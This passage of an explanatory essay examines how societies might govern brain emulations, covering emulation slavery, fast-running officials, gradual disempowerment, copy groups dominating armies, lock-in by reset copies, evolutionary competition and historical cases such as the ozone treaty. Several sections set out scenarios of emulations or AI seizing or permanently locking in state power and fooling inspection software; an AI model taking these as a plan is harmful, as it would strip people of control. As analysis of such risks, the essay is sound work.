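The profit from not paying an enslaved emulation is close to zero once competition has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, but it could be large before then. If emulated specialists charge $200 an hour and cost $50 an hour to run, a slave earns her owner $150 an hour. Slavery would therefore be most profitable in the early years, when courts had the least experience with the new law. Even later, an owner could gain by making a slave work longer hours, or by stealing a trained copy to avoid paying for her training.

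Full self-ownership would create a different problem. A surgeon might borrow money to train and then make a thousand copies, who share the cost. If one sells another copy cheaply to a rival hospital, she undercuts the others, and nobody will want to pay for such training again. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict what an individual copy can sell. Copies would need something like the agreements that business partners sign.

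All these rights depend on somebody checking what happens inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman compare the necessary inspectors to the services that protect children from abuse. They suggest a digital inspector could examine everything on a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. This would protect privacy better than a human search, provided both sides trusted the inspector. Once hardware was cheap, owners might still be able to hide copies with encryption.

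### Parliaments at human speed

Even well-written laws can arrive too late for people who live much faster than the legislators.

| | Five times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience during a four-year term of government | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| Experience during an 18-month lawsuit | 7½ years | 150 years | 1,500 years |
| Calendar time for four years of experience | 10 months | 15 days | 35 hours |

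Governments could probably cope with emulations running at five times human speed. Annual elections would give each parliament a term of five years as emulations experience them, and courts could measure prison sentences and notice periods in experienced time. An emulation waiting for a verdict could pause until it came, though she would lose her wages while paused. At a thousand times human speed, an election every four experienced years would mean one every day and a half, and biological voters could not follow the campaigns or judge the results. The hardware limits on speed would give institutions some protection from this at first.

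Emulations could staff the courts and agencies. An emulated judge running at five times human speed could hear a ten-week trial in two weeks, and an emulated regulator could investigate a fraud about as fast as emulated accountants committed it. Copies of experienced officials would also fill new posts immediately, which would make it easy to expand the government as the economy grew.

Emulations would then do much of the governing. A biological parliament could still pass general laws and leave the details to fast officials, much as parliaments now set a goal for a central bank and let it choose interest rates. The faster the officials run, the less control this leaves biological humans. Suppose a biological minister leaves the office for 16 hours. At five times human speed, her officials experience a little over three days before she returns, so she can read a summary and overrule them.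 At a thousand times, they experience nearly two years, and most of their decisions have already led to others.

A minister could be scanned too, so that she could keep up with her department. But *The Age of Em* predicts that strong central rule will become more feasible when leaders can run faster than others and put copies of themselves in trusted posts. Biological citizens might still elect a leader every four years, but they would know less and less about what the leader did between elections.

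Caplan, Bostrom and Shulman all worry that fast minds would pass through a lot of history in a short time. This worry applies to wars and revolutions as well as to property. Suppose an upheaval happens once per century of experience. A human with 50 years left to live would face two or three if society ran at five times human speed, and 500 at a thousand times.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that security would require extremely stable institutions, and suggest "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement or a constitution. Emulations might offer a simpler version. Rival parties could choose an emulated judge they both trusted, save a copy of her on the day she took office, and run a fresh copy for every case. Her opinions would not drift, and nobody could gradually corrupt her. However, she would make the same mistakes every time, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that this kind of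 technology could enforce a tyrant's rule just as reliably. A government would take a large risk if it made such a court permanent before trying it for a few decades.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Biological humans could keep their votes and still lose influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many small advances in AI, without a sudden takeover. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need them to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to care what citizens want, and citizens have fewer ways to put pressure on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which depend less on taxpayers because they live on income such as oil revenue.

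*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that ordinary people have more influence now than they have had for most of history. Industry brought large numbers of workers together in cities, where they could organise damaging strikes, and governments came to rely on taxing millions of people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. They also warn that fixing one institution can put more strain on another. For example, using taxes and public payments to offset falling wages would make biological humans rely on the state when it needed them least.

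Most of this argument still applies if the replacements are emulations. A government loses a biological worker's income tax whether an AI or an emulation takes the job. Emulations' wages would barely cover their upkeep, leaving little to tax, so governments would depend mainly on taxes from the owners of land and data centres. Those owners would probably get a good deal of attention from ministers.

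Emulations can sympathise with biological humans and refuse orders, as an elite unit did in Moscow in 1991, or go on strike. But a strike works only if the employer can't replace the strikers. An employer with the right to run saved copies can restart the same workers from the week before they became angry. Ownership law therefore affects whom governments depend on, as well as working conditions. If emulations control their own saved copies, governments continue to depend on a large number of people, but if the emulations' owners control them, governments depend on a few companies.

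Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic, arguing that clever uploads would find a way to take all of biological humans' income unless the uploads chose to provide some welfare. That seems too strong while emulations still have ties to biological relatives.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of several replies to the gradual disempowerment argument, accepts that states may stop looking after citizens whose work has no value, but sees little reason to think that everybody would lose power. If AI does what its owners want, the heads of leading states and companies should keep control, and power would become concentrated in their hands. Emulations make this even more likely, because powerful people could have themselves scanned. This offers some comfort to people who worry about human extinction, but very little to those who don't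 already hold power.

Oil states provide some evidence that people can stay comfortable. Norway was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies became rich before their people had much say in government, and have since kept their citizens well off without giving them much power. So good institutions can survive a windfall if they predate it, and even rulers who face no real elections may share the money. But no state has yet been able to do without its people entirely. Norwegians still do most of Norway's work and pay a great deal of tax, and Gulf rulers still need loyal citizens in their armies and ministries.

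Biological humans might also keep up by employing fast minds to represent them. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that AIs working for a corporation can share information and act together, while personal AIs with different users and different goals may struggle to coordinate. The same would be true of emulations, because a thousand copies of one company lawyer would already agree on most things, while a million delegates representing a million people would have a lot to negotiate. Trade unions and political parties already deal with a similar problem by letting many people choose one representative, so sharing delegates could help. But people would have to pay for them, and in the early years even one would cost thousands of dollars an hour.

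Governments could also slow the change down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If emulations arrived before AI, it would probably be because governments had interrupted AI development, so they would have some practice at slowing a technology. But they might be less willing to limit emulations, which would already be earning money for their countries.

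The best protection is probably to write the rules while biological humans still hold nearly all the votes and most of the property. A constitution could require separate majorities of biological and emulated voters for any change to voting rights, property or public payments. In Belgium, certain laws already need a majority of both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members of parliament. This slows Belgian politics, but it prevents either group from outvoting the other. A biological veto would last as long as emulated judges, police and soldiers were willing to enforce it.

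## Groups of copies, competition and the loss of human values

Emulated judges, police and soldiers might stop enforcing a constitution for two opposite reasons. Copies of one person could act together and take over the state. Or there might be nobody in control, and competition could push every government and firm to abandon whatever slowed it down, including the rules that protect biological humans and much of what makes life enjoyable.

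### Why copy groups might win

Shulman makes the case that groups of copies, which he calls "superorganisms", would come to dominate. He argues that their members would be much better workers than other emulations because each would accept deletion if it served the group.

People get tired, bored and distracted, so their best hour is far better than their average one. An employer could start a copy of a programmer from her best saved state whenever a short task arrives, then delete the copy and run a fresh one on the same hardware. For a longer job, one copy could learn the background first, and the employer could then save her new state and split the work among copies of it.

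Shulman thinks restarting copies at their peak might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For example, an emulation who works 8 of every 24 hours she experiences, at 60% of her best, produces the equivalent of 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 hours of work at her best. Copies restarted at their peak could produce 24 on the same hardware, five times as much, ignoring the time it takes to load each copy. A programmer who wanted her own life to continue would refuse to work this way, but a member of a copy group would agree because other copies would carry on with what she cared about.

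Some people may already have views suited to a group of copies. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters is the continuation of someone's memories and character, rather than personal identity. On this view, deleting a recent copy is a small loss. Shulman adds that a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her plans. Even a selfish person could create a copy group, because if she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she will want them to care about each other and could train them to.

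If competition pushes wages down to the cost of hardware, a group with even a modest advantage can outbid self-interested emulations for computers. Suppose a copy group starts with 1% of the emulation population and grows 10% a month faster than everyone else. It draws level after *n* months, where

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ = 1, so *n* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

The group would make up half the population after four years and 99% after eight.

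Members could also trust one another without contracts. They would have no reason to undercut each other by selling further copies cheaply, so the group could spend the profits on better training. To stop their aims from drifting, each member could agree to be deleted after a short period and replaced by a fresh copy from the original saved state.

### Armies, wars and inspectors

Copies of one officer's saved emulation could staff an army, a police force and a civil service with people who agree about everything important. Shulman imagines as many as one such officer for every other resident. These copies could uphold a democratic constitution or run a permanent tyranny.

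He also expects copy groups to take greater risks in war. Suppose a country can destroy its rival by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a copy group could treat the losses as routine deletions and replace its members once it had built new hardware.

The example understates the harm the war would do. Rebuilding tenfold takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings of the economy, which is a little over three months if it doubles every month but five years if it doubles every 18 months. A third country could attack in the meantime. Nobody could restore the biological humans who died, so a government that still answered to biological humans would have a strong reason not to strike.

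Countries could ban copy groups, but Shulman expects those that did to fall behind and perhaps give up their bans. Rival groups might then combine by agreement. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different person, sending joint teams of inspectors into both territories. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anyone could read. They could send only short, public messages, and regular resets would stop them from carrying secrets home. If enough states joined, they would form a singleton.

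Readable code might not be enough to create that trust. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 contest to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections. The software had to look honest to expert judges but let one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Two states that relied on shared inspection software would have to worry about the same trick.

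### How far shared aims would reach

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson observed that evolution and human organisations have both produced a lot of shared loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones. A brain's aims are more unified than a family's, and a firm's are more unified than a nation's. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. For example, two copies of a general might each send troops to the same bridge and leave another undefended.

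He also thought that a group that keeps resetting its workers to a single saved state would innovate less. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the group lets its copies keep learning, their values may diverge along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a great deal of work.

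Hanson's other objection is that property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before her creation to start with certain resources and to have her life end when she can no longer pay for it. Society needs property law anyway, to stop other people's copies from stealing or enslaving her, so applying it among her own copies would cost little extra. He concluded that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do now, but saw no reason to expect one covering the whole world.

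The argument about contracts assumes that courts will enforce them. If the law lets a copy who was due to be deleted choose storage instead, employers of self-interested emulations lose some of the advantage of using short-lived workers. Copy groups keep that advantage because their members never go to court, so a humane law could help copy groups spread.

Hanson's point about learning is stronger, and it suggests that copy groups would be most dangerous in jobs that involve force. Copies restarted from the same saved state every morning wouldn't be much use as engineers or managers, because they would forget what they learned each day, but they could do a good deal of harm as guards, censors or soldiers. So copy groups could dominate these jobs even if they never dominated the whole economy.

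Competition law offers a partial remedy. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies. Splitting a copy group the same way would achieve less, because the staff of all 34 companies would still want the same things. A better rule would limit the share of jobs in any army, police force or court that copies of one person could hold. National governments could enforce this at first, while emulations were few and their hardware was easy to find. A worldwide commission strong enough to break up any group anywhere would itself be a singleton.

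### Rule by saved copies

A group of copies that took over the world might last much longer than any past regime. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, discusses four things that have brought down or changed governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. A world government staffed by copies would have no foreign enemies, its leaders would not age, and its officers would not join a coup.

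Loyal staff may matter more than leaders who never die. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Bryan Caplan, however, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

A regime could also settle what its founders meant by restarting their saved emulations and asking them, even about technologies they had never imagined. Nobody can do this with the people who wrote the Bible. To limit the influence of whoever briefed the founders, the regime could wake several copies, brief each one differently, and let them argue before they voted. It could also reset emulated staff with routine jobs every day, and use freshly reset copies to supervise those who needed longer memories.

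Storing these minds accurately would be relatively easy. If each copy of a stored number has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue fixed aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible, but say much less about how likely it is.

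The paper's argument assumes AI that does every task as well and as cheaply as a person. Cheap emulations would nearly meet that assumption, but they would also want safety, status and sex. The paper cites such desires as a reason to expect well-designed AI to be more reliable than people. Founders who woke after a thousand years might be horrified by what their regime had done in their name. A tyranny that relied on emulations alone would probably be less durable than one that AI could sustain, but three centuries of it would still be a bad outcome.

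Permanent control might also begin without a coup. In a society of fast minds, biological humans would face many upheavals in one lifetime, so they could reasonably vote for a few decades of enforced stability. According to the paper, a government elected to provide this could extend its control gradually, without deciding at the start what it wanted to make permanent. Voters could reduce the danger by protecting a procedure, such as free elections, while leaving policies open to change.

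### When nobody is in control

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes the opposite failure. He argues that evolution may not keep making things better, even though it produced consciousness and civilisation. He offers two ways it could go wrong, without claiming that either will happen.

In the first, engineers learn to separate the brain's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different people. An emulated accountant finds it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialist than to do her own. Then she buys language, and eventually decisions about her personal life, from a company that scans her goals and manages her affairs. Emulations who keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose business to those who don't. In the end the economy might consist of complex, highly capable systems that contain no conscious beings.

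Bostrom admits that abilities may work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, since a module for mathematics might have to fit the ones for language and decisions. A market in modules would also require far more brain science than emulation does. A project that can copy a brain without understanding it can't extract that brain's ability to do arithmetic, so governments should have some time between the first emulation and the first market in modules.

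The other scenario needs no new science. Emulations stay conscious, but those who work without a break outcompete those who make time for friends, music and sport. Some people today would give up their leisure to get ahead, and after enough copying most emulations could descend from them.

One reason for hope is that apparently useless activities can be useful as displays. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke shows wit. Bostrom doubts that this would save much of what we value. Emulations can reproduce without attracting a mate, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Some displays have little value anyway, such as the Kwakiutl ceremonies in which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. In the discussion on *Superintelligence 17*, a commenter asked why men don't already try to attract women by showing them an accounting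 firm's certificate on their phones. The reply was that the first man to try it would look weird. Custom might similarly protect jokes and dancing among emulations for a while, but an employer choosing between a thousand applicants would probably prefer the certificate.

Governments could check every copy against its original, which would prevent copying errors. But emulations would still change as they learned, and some of the people scanned would be ruthless from the start. Bostrom therefore prefers to change incentives by taxing outsourced modules and subsidising minds that keep their full range of abilities. He doubts that markets alone would protect what people value, because ruthless competitors might steal from everyone else, people's preferences might change, and millions who want music to exist in a thousand years might each leave others to pay for it.

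### How fast selection would work

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on what happens to a country that adopts such policies alone. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One puts everything into growth and doubles its output every 18 months. The other pays for leisure and takes 20 months. After *t* months, the second economy's size relative to the first is

2^(*t*/20) ÷ 2^(*t*/18) = 2^(−*t*/180).

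The ratio of the leisured country's output to its rival's halves every 15 years. In the first 15 years, the leisured country becomes 512 times richer and its rival 1,024 times richer, so the leisured country's share of their combined output falls from a half to a third. After 60 years, its share is 6%. If the rival's economy doubled every month and the leisured one again grew 10% more slowly, the ratio would halve every ten months.

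Bostrom distinguishes dying out from shrinking as a share of the total, but regards even shrinking as a disaster, because others use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. By the less demanding thresholds for a good enough outcome, a country that is 512 times richer is doing very well, provided it can defend itself. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

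Slower growth would therefore give governments decades to notice the problem and negotiate a common tax, while monthly doubling would give them perhaps a year or two. Bostrom warns that governments might cut their leisure policies sooner because they expect to lose. A leisured country that took 15 years to lose half its relative size would be under less pressure to cut them.

### Races for what nobody owns

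Property law can slow this kind of competition only where things have owners. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star and can't enforce a claim to a star before they arrive. The first ship to land gets the star, so the fastest colonists end up owning the frontier.

Suppose each colony launches *N* ships, and it takes *A* launches for one ship to survive the journey. The number of new colonies per old colony at the frontier is

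*G* = *N* ÷ *A*.

If *G* is above 1, some colonists can leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, lose more ships, and still keep up their numbers, so they pull ahead of everyone else. This continues until *G* = 1, when a colony might launch a thousand ships and lose 999. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind rush to catch up instead of building anything lasting.

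The result depends on many generations of uncontrolled selection, and Hanson acknowledges that he did not properly consider coordination between colonies. *Space races* notes that long journeys would mean few generations, so selection might have much less effect. Assadi mentions that colonists could also avoid the result by racing as hard as anybody and pursuing other aims once rivals can no longer catch up. Instructions for what to do after arrival would weigh almost nothing, so carrying them would barely slow a ship. Even if they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Colonists would have to keep their original aims through the whole race, and the methods that could preserve a tyranny's aims might help them do so.

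Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The best time to coordinate would be before the first ships leave, when a few governments might still control every launch site. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty stops states from claiming territory in space, but governments still disagree about what companies may take from it. Failing to coordinate would waste most of what the future could contain, but it need not make anybody on Earth poorer, so it counts mainly against the most demanding threshold for a good enough outcome.

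### Are evolved values bad?

Hanson is less troubled than Bostrom by where evolution might lead. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that our descendants will eventually know, directly and abstractly, that they want more descendants. He finds this disturbing but has got used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird. The only way he can see to avoid it is a strong government over the whole civilisation that almost stops change, and he fears that it would slowly rot. He doesn't think avoiding that future is worth this.

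He allows that the best way to have many descendants might sometimes also serve other values. People's love of their children, for example, evolved because it helped those children survive. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that selection can favour cooperation, and notes that people seem to have become less violent and less racist. It also cites experiments in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People reject unfair offers less often when more money is at stake. The paper infers that cooperation grows with wealth, since any given sum matters less to a rich person. This gives little reassurance about emulations on subsistence wages, because every offer would matter a great deal to them.

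The history of farming shows that competition can make life worse for a long time. According to Assadi, early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won fights over territory. Hardly anyone would have chosen that change. He accepts that evolution has produced many good things, but thinks it would be strange if success in competition matched moral value perfectly.

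Emulations would start with human motives, but this does little to guarantee that they would keep human values. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) paraphrases a recent book on AI risk as arguing that knowing a mind's evolutionary origins is little help in predicting what it will want in a different setting. The same reasoning applies to emulations, whose human motives evolved in small bands but who might live as a thousand copies in a data centre.

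Assadi gives two reasons why competition does so little to shape people's values today. Most people live well above subsistence, so they can keep unprofitable habits. Technology also changes so quickly that the most competitive way of life is overtaken before it can spread everywhere. Emulations would remove the first protection, but the second would remain, and perhaps grow stronger, until technology stopped advancing.

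Regulating reproduction would change which traits selection favours, but it would not end selection. Hanson argues that if a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing that government. Requiring a licence for each new copy might favour emulations who kept up their friendships and their music, as Bostrom would like. It would also favour skilled lobbyists, who might change the licensing rules after enough generations.

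### Between one ruler and none

Bostrom and Hanson largely agree that the choice is between a singleton and endless competition. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution for good, because selection between countries would undo whatever one country did alone. Hanson (2003) wrote in an online discussion that, without unified control, "there is simply no such thing as taking over evolution" in the long run. They disagree about whether a bad singleton or endless competition is worse. Shulman's copy groups would make a singleton easier to create, which would raise the risk of a bad one and lower the risk of endless competition.

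Bostrom (2006) writes in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and his examples elsewhere include a democratic world government and a stable alliance of leading powers. But Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no freer neighbour to embarrass it, and could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A singleton with enough power to keep all emulations from working themselves to exhaustion could also prevent them from criticising it.

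Assadi considers two alternatives to world government. One is strong coordination between independent states, and the other is a defensive advantage so large that a country can safely ignore its competitors. If competition will decide the future unless at least one of the three exists, the chance that it does so is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

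where each chance after the first assumes that the earlier solutions have failed. With illustrative values of 80%, 70% and 60%, the product is about 34%. Someone would need to be very sure of at least one solution to dismiss the danger.

People sometimes coordinate successfully without a ruler. In the 1970s, licensed fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one place each day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. Governments have also cooperated to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Assadi suggests that countries could strengthen such agreements by depositing money that they would lose if they cheated.

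Several narrow agreements on emulations would be safer than one powerful body. One treaty could set a minimum tax on hardware, another could limit groups of copies in armies, and a third could cover claims in space, each with different inspectors. If one failed or fell under somebody's control, the others might survive. As a further check, Bostrom suggests that an individual emulation who plans to alter herself could first make a copy with the power to reverse the changes if it disapproves.

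A group of copies that worked for a government would be the hardest to restrain. A competition authority can break up a private company, but hardly an army that obeys the president and has no members who would refuse an order. Legislatures would therefore have to limit such armies before the first one existed, and each rival state would have to believe that the others were doing the same. Such an army would at least be hard to hide in the early years.

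This middle course would have to last for some decades to protect the biological humans alive at the start. To preserve most of the future's potential value, it would have to last until something more permanent replaced it. If selection resumed after two centuries of successful treaties, it could remove whatever the treaties had protected.

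## The record of existing institutions with new dangers

Legislators who limited armies of copies in advance would be acting on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. Governments have faced new dangers before, but people who know that history disagree about what to expect.

Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) recorded one such disagreement, about threats to humanity in general, not emulations. Holden Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which recommends charities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

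Karnofsky argued that people had built the modern world mostly by doing things that were plainly good, without picturing where it would lead. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," he said. He also thought society was getting better at handling odd problems, because richer and safer people have more time to notice them. His evidence included GiveWell, which he doubted he could have started 20 years earlier.

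Yudkowsky drew a diagram that separated business as usual from "something weird happens", and he expected the events that decide humanity's future to fall in the second branch. New products usually start out expensive and get cheaper, which gives everyone time to see them coming. He feared technologies that would skip the expensive stage. Emulations might not skip it, since the first ones would be very expensive.

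In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, neither side disputed that ordinary good works have a good record. But Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that economic growth speeds up AI more than it speeds up work on making AI safe.

### A letter to the president

Yudkowsky gave the atomic bomb as an example of a weird emergency that people had handled. The physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw the bomb and got Albert Einstein to send a letter to President Roosevelt, and the Manhattan Project followed. Yudkowsky thought President Obama would never read such a letter. Karnofsky replied that a letter to the president is only one of the ways a society can notice something.

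Einstein's letter, dated 2 August 1939, achieved less than the story suggests. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, an official US history, more than two months passed before Roosevelt met the adviser who brought it to him. Roosevelt then set up a committee, and the first funding was $6,000, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005). The full-scale effort began on 6 December 1941, 28 months after the letter. The official history counts Roosevelt's approval of uranium research as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. But MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration.

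Szilárd also persuaded physicists to withhold many sensitive results, but the effort collapsed when one laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in France, declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. By Grace's account, that paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilárd's request for restraint was less successful than his request for governments to build something, which they acted on slowly. Most of the rules that emulations would need are also requests for restraint.

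In an earlier discussion, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky predicted that people cooperate once they recognise a technology as dangerous, and he wanted to check this against history. Yudkowsky said he would be much more hopeful about AI if its disasters grew gradually, so that people could plot them on "neat charts". In 2014 he added that money goes into prevention only after something has gone wrong on a large scale. A government that acted before any disaster would be evidence against that claim.

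Yudkowsky's example of a recent failure was poor. He said the world was doing badly at removing nuclear weapons from the former Soviet republics, but Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus had sent all of theirs to Russia by the end of 1996.

### The ozone layer

The ozone treaty is the best support for Karnofsky's view. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two dozen countries signed the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987, 28 months after that report and 13 years after the first warning. Rich countries largely stopped producing CFCs in 1996, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to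 recover around 2066.

Whether this counts against Yudkowsky depends on whether the ozone hole was a disaster or only a warning of one. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) looked briefly at the case and suggested that policy-makers may have solved a global risk surprisingly quickly, though people still debate whether they acted soon enough.

The problem was also unusually easy to solve. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, which alone made about a quarter, could also sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. The first version would only have halved CFC production, but governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992. Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists found more of one banned CFC in the air than there should have been. They traced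 much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon fell sharply.

Emulations would share one of these features at first, because only a few projects could afford to run them. But they would lack a good substitute, because the obvious replacement for a cheap emulated worker is AI, which the claim assumes doesn't exist yet. A response as fast as the one after the discovery of the ozone hole would come well in time if emulations took a decade to become cheap, but slightly late if better software made them cheap in two years.

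### Nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though more than 10,000 exist. In *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on how leaders will handle AI, the former GiveWell researcher Jonah Sinick gives this as a reason for optimism.

Governments were slow to control nuclear weapons, and fear did much to make them act. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first treaty restricting tests in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and first limited their arsenals in 1972. The world's total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. But Glaser (2025) warned in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number of nuclear weapons is increasing again for the first time since the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting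 American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Individual judgement sometimes mattered more than treaties. By most accounts, during the Cuban missile crisis the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from practice depth charges wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

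A record without nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of one is *p* each year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 is

(1 − *p*)⁸¹.

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of having avoided one so far would be 44%, so the record would be unsurprising even at that level of risk. Someone with 50 years left to live would then have about a 40% chance of seeing a nuclear war. After a short investigation for MIRI, Sinick himself thought that even a 1% chance of all-out war over Cuba would be evidence against leaders' competence, because they had strong personal reasons to avoid it.

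The arms race is a good model for competition between states that use emulations, since each would fear falling behind. The near misses are a weaker comparison. They ended safely partly because the people involved differed from one another, and an army staffed by copies of one officer would lack that protection.

### COVID-19

Officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January, but most European and American governments took few strong measures until mid-March. If infections double every three and a half days, they increase 4,096-fold in those six weeks.

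Researchers and companies did much better than governments. Britain authorised a Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after the virus's genome was published. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years. Distribution was slower, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Governments did not adopt a pandemic treaty until May 2025, and they left the rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines to a later annex.

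Deaths at home forced most governments to act against COVID-19, as Yudkowsky's view predicts. But earlier, smaller outbreaks had led some governments to prepare. Taiwan did so after suffering badly from SARS in 2003, and it recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

*Hinges and crises* argues that the COVID-19 pandemic is a useful comparison for other dangers if governments have some role, the risk is at least partly visible, and the public is engaged. Emulations would probably meet all three conditions. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* is gloomier and advises people to rely less on governments doing far better than they ever have, though it doesn't treat COVID-19 as proof that governments always fail.

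That advice is less damaging to the claim about emulations, which is only that institutions' usual performance would be good enough. Their response to COVID-19 was good enough for humanity to survive, but partly through luck, because the virus killed about 1% or fewer of the people it infected. The same delays with a far deadlier virus could have done much more harm.

Like the virus, copies of an emulation can multiply in days while institutions delay, though only until the available chips run out. In the early years, that limit would give people a kind of protection they didn't have against the virus.

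### People and animals without a vote

Emulations might at first be unable to vote, and biological humans might eventually have votes that count for little. Institutions have usually been slow to help groups with little or no voting power.

British campaigners organised against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire. The forced "apprenticeships" that replaced slavery ended in 1838, 51 years after the campaign began. Mass petitions and revolts both helped, including an 1831 revolt in Jamaica that involved up to 60,000 enslaved people. To get the law through, Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers, and Brazil did not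 abolish slavery until 1888.

In these cases, an owner profits from the labour and has friends in the legislature. Emulations would have some advantages over enslaved people, because the first ones would have been citizens and would have relatives who vote. But an owner could pause an emulation before she organised anything. The British case is reassuring for biological humans who own property, because Parliament took great care to compensate slave owners even when it abolished slavery.

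Farmed animals have done worse, because they can't petition or revolt. The British campaigner Ruth Harrison exposed conditions on factory farms in a 1964 book, but the European Union's ban on bare battery cages for hens didn't take full effect until 2012. People still slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Most of the suffering happens inside buildings that few voters ever enter, and mistreatment of emulations in a data centre would be even harder to see.

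### AI in 2025 and 2026

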